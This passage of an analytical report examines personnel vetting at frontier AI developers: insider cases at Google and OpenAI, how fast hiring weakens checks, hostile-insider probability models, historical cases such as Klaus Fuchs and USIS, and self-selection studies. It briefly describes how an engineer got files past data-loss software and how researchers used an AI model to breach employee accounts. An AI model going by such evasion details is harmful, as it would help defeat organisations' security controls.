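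The background check may have been accurate but about a different man. To catch the new hire before he started, Exabeam needed evidence that the name belonged to the person on the screen. It could, for example, have asked him to bring his passport to an office.

One company caught a new hire on his first day, when a threat-intelligence feed matched his username to North Korean activity as he signed in. These feeds are regularly updated lists of names, addresses and files that investigators have linked to attackers. The security team isolated his laptop and watched for five hours as he installed remote-control software and tried to take company data. They gave the laptop's delivery address to the FBI, which shut down a "laptop farm", a house or office full of such machines, in the same area about a week later.

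The warning came from existing information. If the feed listed the username before Exabeam made its offer, a search then would probably have identified the candidate at almost no cost. Exabeam also credits its own AI agent with connecting several minor alerts within seconds. Exabeam sells that product, so the claim should be treated with some caution, but the match in the feed came first.

### Linwei Ding at Google

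Linwei Ding had no need for a false identity. He moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked at several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A good background check that year would have confirmed this history. It would also have recorded that he was a Chinese national, like many honest engineers in the industry.

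According to the indictment, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he first uploaded Google secrets to a personal account on 21 May 2022. That June, a young Chinese technology company emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company. No check in 2019 could have found the offer or the company.

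Later checks could have found much more. Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and took part in meetings where investors heard that he owned 20 percent of the first company. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either business. A search of Chinese company records might have revealed them. A required declaration of outside work might have done so too, or at least forced him to lie in writing. In December 2023, while he was back in China, someone else scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work. His login records for that month may have shown that he was not there.

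Google's monitoring also had a gap. Ding allegedly pasted text from company files into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which got them past the software meant to stop confidential files from leaving. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors. The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right, Google was relying on the honesty of many people, and better screening of Ding would have reduced the risk from only one of them.

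It is also doubtful whether Linwei Ding was a spy in the legal sense. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, ruling that the evidence could not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. If Google had asked him in 2022 whether he was working for a foreign government, he might have said no and believed it, but it would have been harder for him to honestly deny having other jobs.

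### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. Judge Alex Tse first kept him in custody as a flight risk but later released him on a $1 million bond, his lawyer confirmed on 24 November 2026. A trial is expected in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

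OpenAI hired Alfozan, who had excellent credentials, in July 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* reports that he had a degree from MIT, had interned at Microsoft and two other technology companies, had worked as an engineer at Meta for five years and had been on the founding team of a San Francisco start-up. He had been a permanent US resident since 2020. He is also listed as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, which he joined around the same time as a Saudi prince.

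If he joined the firm before July 2025, a review of foreign business ties could have found his role on the firm's website. That would have justified asking him what he did for the firm and perhaps barring him from OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia. But such a tie is a very weak predictor that someone will bug a conference room, because an engineer who has done well abroad is the sort of person an investment firm at home would want as a partner.

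Most of the prosecution's evidence concerns 2026. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, says prosecutors found more than 160 hours of recordings on the engineer's laptop and allege that he recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks of September. They also say he was in contact with Saudi Arabia's communications ministry in August and September. His lawyers reply that the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence, and they call him an over-curious tinkerer. In an October filing, prosecutors left the motive open, writing that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

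Rejecting him over the Riyadh firm would have been a false positive if he is innocent. If he is guilty, it would have been right, though possibly by luck, because nobody has shown that he meant any harm in July 2025. A routine inspection found the device. Prosecutors also say that he had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. On their account, a better lock might have stopped him without anyone having to judge his character.

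### What defenders of screening can claim

Defenders of screening can accept nearly all of this and still want to keep it, because screening has uses besides detecting spies.

Another possible benefit of screening is deterrence. The National Research Council believed that polygraph programmes probably deter some bad applicants, discourage violations and prompt confessions. These benefits depend on people believing in the test, whether or not it works. The council also warned that officials who share this belief may neglect other protections, and that good employees may leave because they fear a false accusation. Similarly, a company that exaggerates its checks to deter spies may lead its own managers to trust those checks too much.

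To measure deterrence, a company could announce a new check for some roles before others and compare how many applicants withdraw. The comparison would be crude, since honest applicants may also withdraw if they dislike intrusive questions. For existing staff, the company could introduce rescreening team by team and compare how often teams with and without it commit small breaches, such as copying work files to a personal account. Attempted espionage is too rare to compare this way.

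The case for screening out impostors is stronger. They may be fairly common among remote applicants, and an employer can check someone's identity now, whereas a disloyal intention may not exist yet. Better identity checks cost much less than investigating someone's loyalties, and they take perhaps an hour of an honest applicant's time. Their benefit is also the easiest to measure, because a company could pay testers to apply with false identities and forged papers, without warning the recruiters, and count how many reach their first day.

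Defenders also say that screening is one layer among several. Suppose that monitoring and access limits stop half of all hostile insiders. Adding a hiring check that stops one in five would cut the share who succeed from 50 percent to 40, provided that it works equally well on the insiders the other measures would miss. Even a weak check may be worth having for an organisation guarding something as valuable as model weights.

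The espionage records show how much the layers of security after initial screening matter. Of the spies in Herbig's database who began in 1990 or later, the authorities intercepted 28 percent before they passed on anything. Surveillance accounted for 36 percent of the known methods of detection, and tips from other people for 22 percent. Suspicious polygraph results appear only in a category that combines them with several other methods. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of screening, because a spy whom an agency rejected as an applicant would never have entered the database.

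### Training staff to notice spies

Of the security measures, espionage training involves ordinary employees most directly. Mint describes a scenario that OpenAI has presented to its staff, in which a spy regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, makes small talk with an employee who does the same, and gradually asks about work. Trainers also warn about people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafes or attempt seduction. In one of their stories, a foreign intelligence service sends a blonde woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turns her away, it sends a redhead and then a young man.

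Everyday precautions are probably more useful. Staff should not wear the company logo outside the office, and they should fit their laptops with privacy screens.

Most of this prepares employees for an approach by an outsider. But in Herbig's recent group, 39 of the 66 people whose route into espionage is known volunteered. Friends or relatives recruited 11, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16. Heuer says about 75 percent of cleared Americans who became spies either volunteered or were recruited by a close friend who had volunteered. It won't deter an employee who has already decided to sell secrets, but it might make his colleagues quicker to report him, and tips catch a good many spies.

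These proportions come from Americans, most of them in or around government. They may not hold for AI companies, which employ many foreign nationals whose families live where another state could pressure them. A company could get its own evidence by hiring actors to approach staff with and without the training, much as security teams send fake phishing emails, and comparing how many in each group report the contact.

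Testing the layers together is harder. A company can record which layer raised the first alarm in each real case, and it can ask trusted employees to simulate a theft and see what stops them. Neither method measures how many hostile people the original check cleared. For that, the company would have to investigate some of the people it cleared. In the worked example, the check clears about 4,746 people, one of whom is hostile. A thorough investigation of 500 of them, chosen at random, would have roughly an 11 percent chance of including that person. Several companies would probably have to pool their results for years before they could estimate how many hostile people they miss.

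## How rapid growth weakens vetting

The imaginary company in the last section had 5,000 employees, and nobody joined or left. Real frontier developers have been doubling or tripling their staff in a year. This growth puts more people in a position to do harm and makes each check harder to do well.

### Headcounts since 2023

The most reliable headcount is Anthropic's for September 2026, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes from the company's S-1, the registration document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that an amended filing put growth since the end of 2024 at more than fivefold. That agrees with the end-2024 count in *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investors' website. The end-2025 count comes from Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future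 After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). The two earliest counts come from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, which describes a single year, probably 2023.

OpenAI's first figure dates from the week in November 2023 when nearly all its staff signed a letter demanding the return of their dismissed chief executive. The next two come from *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), an essay by Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer there. The Financial Times reported the 2026 figure and the hiring plan, citing two unnamed people, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure or the plan.

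| Company | Date | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2023 | about 770 |
| OpenAI | mid-2024 | a little over 1,000 |
| OpenAI | mid-2025 | over 3,000 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 4,500 |
| OpenAI | end of 2026 | 8,000 (plan) |
| Anthropic | start of 2023 (probable year) | 85 |
| Anthropic | later the same year | 300 |
| Anthropic | end of 2024 | about 940 |
| Anthropic | end of 2025 | about 2,300 |
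| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 |

The headcount at Elon Musk's xAI is harder to establish. Musk announced the company in July 2023 with a founding team of 12, including himself. By September 2025, it had roughly 1,500 people writing and labeling training examples alone. It cut at least 500 of them that month and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX had 22,000 employees, including its rocket workforce, when it sold shares to the public that June, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*.

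Anthropic was still recruiting heavily in 2026. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* counts 954 active job advertisements, nearly twice as many as the year before. It also reports 422 new advertisements a month, up from 30 in 2023.

### Why most colleagues are new

Let *g* be the factor by which a company grows in a year, and *a* the share of its original staff who leave during that year. A company that starts with *N* people ends with *gN*. Of the original *N*, (1 − *a*)*N* are still there, and everybody else has less than a year's service. The share of newcomers is therefore:

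1 − (1 − *a*)/*g*

A company that doubles in a year while losing 10 percent of its original staff ends the year with 55 percent newcomers. If it triples, newcomers make up 70 percent. Departures matter less than growth at this pace. In a company that doubles, losing 25 percent of the original staff instead of 5 percent raises the share of newcomers only from about 53 to 63 percent.

French-Owen's essay provides a rough check on the formula. He wrote that OpenAI's headcount tripled in the year after he joined, and that he was by then in the top 30 percent by length of service. The formula gives the same figure if a tenth of the staff who were there when he joined had left.

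Anthropic's staff grew by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, so the growth factor *g* was about 2.7. Tiền Phong reports that Andrew Benson, whose firm Hill.com tracks shareholdings in private companies, told CNN that very few people leave. Even if nobody had left, 63 percent of the staff would have joined within the year. If 10 percent had left, the share would have been 67 percent.

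Machine Heart's *Anthropic's Hiring Secret* reports a lower figure for engineers, based on LinkedIn profiles. Of 1,680 Anthropic engineers, 53 percent had joined in the past year, and the median length of service was 10 months. The figure is lower partly because sales, finance and recruitment expanded faster than technical work. Recent recruits may also be slow to update their profiles.

### The chance of at least one hostile insider

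Growth would matter even if vetting stayed exactly as good as before. Suppose that each person who passes vetting and receives access has probability *p* of being hostile, and that one person's chance does not depend on another's. The chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one hostile insider is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the result is 39 percent for 500 people, 86 percent for 2,000 and 99 percent for 5,000. The rate is an assumption, as in the earlier example. A company that goes from 500 people with access to 2,000 would have to improve its vetting enough to cut the rate to about 1 in 4,000 to keep the risk at 39 percent.

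Here *n* is the number of people with access, which may be far smaller than the number of employees. RAND's third security level allows up to 20 people to copy model weights. At the same rate, the chance that at least one of those 20 is hostile is 2 percent, however many others the company employs.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because hostile insiders may bring each other in. Suppose 2,000 people joined as 1,000 pairs of friends, and each pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, with both members working together. The average number of hostile people would still be two. The chance of having at least one hostile person would fall from 86 to 63 percent, but a company that had one would have at least two, enough to defeat a rule requiring two people's approval.

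Also, *p* is unlikely to stay fixed. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Mint that the concentration of so much value in a few AI companies makes them bigger targets. He invests in companies that sell security products, but the point doesn't depend on his word, because a spy service has more reason to spend years placing someone in a company worth a trillion dollars than in one worth a billion.

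### When checks fall behind hiring

Anthropic added a net total of about 16 people per working day in the first nine months of 2026, not counting replacements for those who left. A computer can search sanctions lists at that pace, but reference checks and interviews about foreign business ties take longer because they depend on other people answering.

If a company hires 200 people a month but its vetting team can finish only 150 checks, after six months 300 checks will be waiting, which is two months' work. The company can make recruits wait and risk losing them to a rival, shorten the checks, or let people start while their checks are pending. Starting early does little harm if newcomers have no sensitive access until their checks are finished, but this isn't possible at a company that gives every engineer most of its code on the first day.

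Rescreening makes the queue longer. RAND recommends a check every six months, so a company with 500 people who have access needs 1,000 checks a year, and one with 2,000 needs 4,000. The company could hire more investigators, but they would also be new hires.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has such a backlog. Anthropic's study of its workforce found that hires per recruiter rose 1.4 times between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. That figure doesn't show whether AI tools removed paperwork and left recruiters as much time as before to examine each candidate, or whether recruiters are spending less time on each one.

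### Referrals from people nobody knows well

Former OpenAI employees who knew one another's work founded Anthropic in 2021. A small group like that can recruit people its members have worked with for years. This is a kind of vetting, because someone in the group has already seen how the candidate handles confidential work and behaves after losing an argument.

A growing company can keep getting referrals because each recruit brings new acquaintances, but the chain of referrals linking new recruits to anyone with long service gets longer. If each person is right about 95 percent of the people they vouch for, all five referrals in a chain will be right only about 77 percent of the time. People also refer candidates they know less well when managers are desperate to fill posts. Someone who says "We overlapped at Meta" may have spent three years on the same team as the candidate or attended one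 meeting with them.

A hostile employee can also use referrals to bring in an accomplice. Someone like Marta Rita Velazquez, who recruited Ana Montes to spy for Cuba, could even receive a bonus for it at a company that pays staff for successful referrals.

Once referrals run short, a fast-growing company must hire strangers and rely on formal checks. Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that people could seek jobs there under false identities to get access to proprietary information, and that outsiders could pressure existing staff, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Growth also changes who applies.

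### Managers who arrived last month

A manager notices that an engineer has started working odd hours only if she knows his usual hours. In the company that doubled, 45 percent of staff have at least a year's service. If managers and their reports were paired at random, both would have been there that long in about 20 percent of pairs. The real figure may be higher because managers probably have longer service than average, but frequent reorganisations would mean that fewer of these pairs have worked together for a year.

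Colleagues are one of the better sources of warning, but someone who has known an engineer for only three months may see worrying behaviour and assume he has always been like that.

A similar problem affects monitoring software that compares what people do now with what they did before. Anthropic's study found that code contributions per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, Financial Express reports. By August, AI agents directed by employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research. An alert that goes off when an engineer opens far more files than last winter would presumably go off for nearly everyone. The company could compare engineers with their current teammates instead, but that would miss suspicious activity by someone whose whole team is new and still exploring the code.

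### Moving between rivals

Frontier developers recruit heavily from one another. Fortune (2025) reports that SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for either company. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that SignalFire also found that Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google.

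A recruit from a rival has a record that can be checked, which is an advantage over a stranger, but the record may leave out what matters most. If a company suspects someone of copying files and lets them resign quietly, its personnel office may tell the next employer only their dates of employment and job title. The recruit may also bring a rival's secrets to the new job and take the new employer's secrets when they leave two years later.

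Two disputes involving OpenAI concern files that employees allegedly took with them. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential material. The next month, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was poaching staff to obtain xAI's secrets. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend its complaint.

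The other dispute is with Apple. In October 2026, Mint reported that Apple and OpenAI had been in litigation over allegations that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs.

Whatever the courts decide, a hiring company has its own reason to care if a recruit brings a former employer's files, because that person may later take the new company's files too. The company can ask recruits to certify that they have brought nothing, and it can keep them off the project most similar to their old one for a few months. However, both measures slow down the recruits it was most impatient to hire.

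### The warnings inside OpenAI

In a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board. The warnings began before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

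Much of the concern was about OpenAI's "monorepo", a single repository that held most of the company's code. Anybody who could access the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have put off some attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

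A shared repository makes the formula's *n* nearly as large as the whole engineering staff. It also undermines access tiers, because if everyone can see the same code, the company ought to vet everyone as thoroughly as its most sensitive project requires. Sharing everything is convenient at a start-up of 100 people, where staff can know each other. If the company still shares everything at 4,500 people, every hire adds to the risk. The first complaints came before most of OpenAI's hiring, which suggests that growth worsened a weakness the company already had.

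OpenAI disputes parts of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It has restricted access to sensitive research documents, and one of Reuters' sources agreed that it had. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job". Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which the company says it now does.

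Some outside evidence supports the employees' side. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. An outsider with an employee's login can see whatever that employee can see, so broad access increases the damage that both stolen accounts and disloyal staff can do.

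Speed was the main reason people gave for the weaknesses. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. A separate investigation, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), describes emails in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. That warning was about AI systems rather than staff, but a vetting team that asks to delay a recruit's start date by a month may well get the same answer.

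In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces a post in which OpenAI announced, on 3 November, that outside researchers from Cathedral Systems would use its models to test its defences. Cathedral said in October that it had hacked into Anthropic. Neither of OpenAI's steps involves screening people.

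### How Britain cleared Klaus Fuchs

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew faster than any AI company has. It began in 1942 and employed about 125,000 people by mid-1944. One of them, the German physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. In 1934, the German consul in Bristol told the British authorities that Fuchs was a communist. MI5, Britain's security service, gave the report little weight because it came from the Nazis. Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, recruited Fuchs to British atomic research in 1941, when many British-born physicists were busy with radar. MI5 also heard from an informant among German refugees that communists knew Fuchs well, but the authorities cleared him anyway. He began passing secrets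 to the Soviets that year.

When Klaus Fuchs sailed for New York with a group of British scientists in December 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, accepted Britain's assurance that they were reliable. Fuchs reached the Los Alamos laboratory in August 1944. Nobody discovered his spying until American codebreakers deciphered wartime Soviet messages that pointed to him. He confessed in January 1950.

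A backlog is a poor explanation for Fuchs's clearance. MI5 had the most important fact about him on file years before he saw any secrets, and it had time to reconsider. The shortage of physicists probably mattered more, because it gave officials a stronger reason not to reject him. A company faces the same pressure when it has found one of the few people who can fix a failing training run.

The case also weakens the argument that managers who know their staff well are more likely to spot a spy. Peierls knew Fuchs well enough to take him in as a lodger, and never suspected him. A long-serving manager may notice when an employee changes, but Fuchs was already a convinced communist when Peierls hired him, so Peierls had no change to notice.

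The Klaus Fuchs case applies best to staff who move between employers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on Britain's clearance of Fuchs, who had by then been spying for two years. A developer that treats five years at a respected rival as proof of reliability takes the same risk with less evidence, because the rival never gave an assurance that it had investigated anyone.

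### USIS and the unfinished checks

USIS shows what can happen to a queue of background checks when a contractor profits from clearing it. The US government created the company in 1996 by privatising its own background investigators, and it became the largest contractor in the field. Its contract required it to review the quality of each investigation before sending it to the Office of Personnel Management, which paid for the work.

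According to the Justice Department, USIS skipped the quality review for at least 665,000 background investigations between 2008 and 2012, about 40 percent of its total, and submitted them as complete. The department alleged that managers did this to meet revenue targets, since USIS was paid for the files it delivered. Blake Percival, a former manager, exposed the practice in a whistleblower lawsuit. In 2015, the company's parent settled without a finding of liability, giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it.

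The number of checks was only part of the cause. The agency paid for completed files and could not easily see whether anyone had reviewed them, so USIS had an incentive to finish quickly, even if that meant skipping the review. An AI company that outsources its background checks and complains only about delays gives its contractor the same incentive.

It could test the firm by adding, say, 20 files with obvious gaps, such as a missing employer. If the firm reviewed only 60 percent of its files, about eight would come back with the gaps unmentioned, even if its reviewers caught every gap in the files they read.

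Replacing a bad contractor can bring back the backlog. The government ended its contracts with USIS in 2014, after hackers broke into the company's systems. Losing so many investigators contributed to a backlog that peaked at about 725,000 cases in 2018.

### What a larger company can afford

Growth can also strengthen vetting, because security has fixed costs that small companies struggle to pay. When Anthropic had 85 employees, RAND's third level would have required a security team of at least two dozen, or 28 percent of the staff. At 5,300 employees, the minimum is 265, or 5 percent. A company of that size can hire specialists in identity fraud or foreign business records, and it can move a recruit to another team while a question about them is open.

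Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders at leading developers in a 2024 inquiry coordinated with the State Department. Edouard Harris, the firm's technology chief, said security was "far lower" at smaller labs than at large companies such as Google and Microsoft, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Harris and his colleagues criticized the leading labs. They heard of staff working on models in the nearest Starbucks, and of a security official who saw no sign of Chinese theft because no similar models had appeared in China. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files even though Google had far more security staff than any start-up.

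A company that is already large is better placed to vet people than one still growing fast. If a company of 5,000 grows by 10 percent in a year and loses 10 percent of its original staff, only about 18 percent of its people are newcomers. It also has a large budget and managers who have known their teams for years. A company that has just grown from 2,000 to 5,000 may have the money, but its new investigators start with a backlog and need time to learn the work.

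AI companies don't have to give more people access as they grow. A developer can hire 1,000 salespeople, for example, without giving anyone else the ability to copy its model weights. At Anthropic, technical staff fell from 61 to 56 percent of employees in a year as other departments expanded faster, Financial Express reports.

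## How self-selection shapes the workforce

A company can vet only the people who apply and keep only those who want to stay. Self-selection is the effect that people's own decisions to apply, stay or leave have on the makeup of a group, as distinct from the effect of the organisation's choices. Engineers select themselves when they decide whether to apply, when they decide whether to accept an offer, and whenever they consider quitting. If the people the company least wants are the most likely to apply, the result is adverse selection.

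### What draws people to AI companies

Some people join AI companies for the mission. Anthropic's *Join the team*, a careers page, calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". OpenAI's *Interview guide* asks for people who are passionate about building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of human intellectual work. These recruits may put up with tedious security rules. But their loyalty is to the mission, so they may leave or leak information if they believe the company has abandoned it.

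Others join for the money. Salaries at Anthropic reach $850,000 before equity, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Most people drawn by high pay are honest, but a rival company can outbid their employer, and in principle a foreign intelligence service can too.

Researchers may also join frontier developers for access to the best models and the most computing power. Compartmentalisation limits that access, so a company that tightens security may lose these researchers first.

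The prospect of influence is the hardest motive for an employer to judge. It draws both people who want to make AI safer and people who want power for its own sake, and both groups will tell an interviewer that they want to help shape an important technology.

Most recruits presumably have several of these motives, and the mix among applicants changes with the company's fortunes. Joining Anthropic in 2021 meant taking a risk on a start-up, whereas by 2026 the company was about to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His concern could be justified even if early employees' views haven't changed, because the company may now attract people with different motives.

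### When power-seekers apply more often

Suppose 10,000 people are qualified to work at an AI company, and 2 percent of them, or 200, chiefly want power. If a tenth of the other 9,800 apply, and the power-seekers are five times as likely to apply, the company receives 980 applications from the others and 100 from the power-seekers. Power-seekers then make up 9.3 percent of applicants.

The company then runs an unusually good screen, which removes half of the power-seekers and nobody else. Even so, 50 of the remaining 1,030 applicants, or 4.9 percent, mainly want power. That is more than twice their share of the qualified population.

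More generally, let *s* be the share of qualified people who chiefly want power, *r* how many times as often they apply as everyone else, and *c* the fraction of them that the screen removes. Their share of those who pass is:

*sr*(1 − *c*) / (*sr*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *s*)

If a group applies *r* times as often as other people, the screen must remove a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of its applicants to bring the group's share back down to its original level, *s*. For a group that applies five times as often, that fraction is 80 percent.

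Differences in who accepts offers and who later leaves can cancel the effect of screening. For example, a company might make an offer to everyone who passes. If 90 percent of the power-seekers accept, but only 60 percent of the others do because they have other offers they like as much, the power-seekers' share rises to 7.1 percent. If 10 percent of the power-seekers and 40 percent of their colleagues then leave over the next few years, that share reaches about 10 percent, which is higher than it was among applicants before screening.

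All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many AI engineers chiefly want power, and few would admit to it in a survey. Power-seekers might even be less likely than other people to apply, rather than five times as likely. If they applied a fifth as often, because they preferred politics or finance, they would make up only 0.4 percent of applicants before any screening. Economists have tested the direction of self-selection for a related trait, dishonesty, and found that it differs between countries.

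### Dice in Bangalore and Copenhagen

*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014) studied 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and wrote down the results, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but honest students would average about 147 points. Half the students reported 164 or more, which an honest student would reach about one time in 20.

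Students who scored above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to say they preferred a government job. That estimate is only marginally significant, but the relationship is clearer when Hanna and Wang use the full range of scores.

To find out whether dice scores were related to real misconduct, they gave the same task to 165 government nurses, paying them in sweets because they could not pay officials in cash. Hanna and another researcher, Iqbal Dhaliwal, had already organised surprise visits to the nurses' health centres for a separate study to record who was absent. Nurses with above-median scores were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be fraudulently absent.

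Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which regularly ranks among the world's least corrupt countries. They recruited 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from one to six, saw a die roll on a screen and then reported the number they had thought of. A correct guess earned two kroner, about 33 cents.

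An honest student would guess right about 6.7 times in 40. If *Y* is the number of correct guesses a student reports, the estimated share of rounds in which they cheated is:

(6/5) × (*Y*/40 − 1/6)

A student who claimed 20 correct guesses would have an estimated cheat rate of 40 percent. The average rate was 36 percent among students who ranked public administration as one of their top two career choices, and 46 percent among the rest.

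Pay explains part of the Danish result. Students who ranked pay among the two most important features of a job cheated more and were less interested in public service, where starting pay for similar graduates is about 5,000 kroner a month lower than in private firms. Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between the sectors at different levels of pay. When the public job paid 20,000 kroner a month less, students who chose it had a cheat rate of 31 percent, compared with 43 percent for those who chose the private job. The gap shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more. The choices were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than real applications.

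The two experiments suggest that an AI company should not assume its applicants are more or less honest than other engineers. The Danish results give some reason to worry about very high pay, but the concern depends on how much more the company pays than the same people could earn elsewhere. A company that only matches an investment fund's pay gives money-minded engineers no special reason to choose it.

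Neither team found a link between students' ability and their honesty. If the same is true of engineers, a harder technical interview will select more skilled engineers but not more trustworthy ones.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about spies. Cheating was common in both groups of students, whereas very few people would copy a company's model weights for a foreign government. Someone who would never lie about a die roll might still leak secrets for a cause they believed in. The percentages also come from students who were mostly considering government jobs or conventional business careers, so it would be a mistake to apply them to machine-learning researchers in San Francisco.

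A company also could not simply add the dice game to its hiring process. The students had no reason to hide their cheating because nobody was deciding whether to employ them, but job applicants would soon learn to report believable numbers.

### Interviews for culture fit

Axios reports that every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced. According to The Decoder, candidates who fail this interview are usually rejected.

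The interview may discourage people who care only about money from applying, and it lets the company turn away those who speak with contempt about safety. Some evidence links real commitment to honesty. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* reports that, among 441 prospective public employees in Denmark, those with a stronger motivation to serve the public cheated much less at dice.

People answering a research questionnaire gain nothing by exaggerating their ideals, whereas a job candidate may gain a fortune. Hanna and Wang asked both students and nurses direct questions about bribery and how people succeed at work. The nurses' answers did not predict their absences, and the students' answers did not consistently predict which jobs they wanted. The dice task did predict both, probably because it was harder to tell what the researchers were looking for. Asking candidates whether they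 would put safety ahead of the share price is also a direct question, so their answers may be a poor guide to how they would behave.

Applicants can easily find out what to say. OpenAI says it looks for "alignment with our mission and values" and recommends that candidates read its Charter, which sets out its principles. Its recruiters also advise candidates to prepare a thoughtful answer about why they want to join (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* advertised an online event with tips on "demonstrating alignment with OpenAI's mission". This guidance helps applicants who have no friends at the company, but it is equally useful to someone with a hidden motive.

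The Decoder reports that some applicants spend an average of $4,600 on coaching. Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company, which should catch people who merely recite its website. But IGotAnOffer, which sells interview preparation, already teaches its customers to show "a healthy degree of skepticism".

In the worked example, the screen removed half of the power-seekers. If coaching meant that it removed only a fifth, they would make up 7.5 percent of those who passed instead of 4.9 percent. If the interviewers also turned away a fifth of everybody else, as they might by rejecting candidates who were too frank, the interview would not change the mix at all. Axios quotes an applicant who told the interviewer "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0". The same was probably true of most people who worked there, but the applicant thought the answer went down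 badly.

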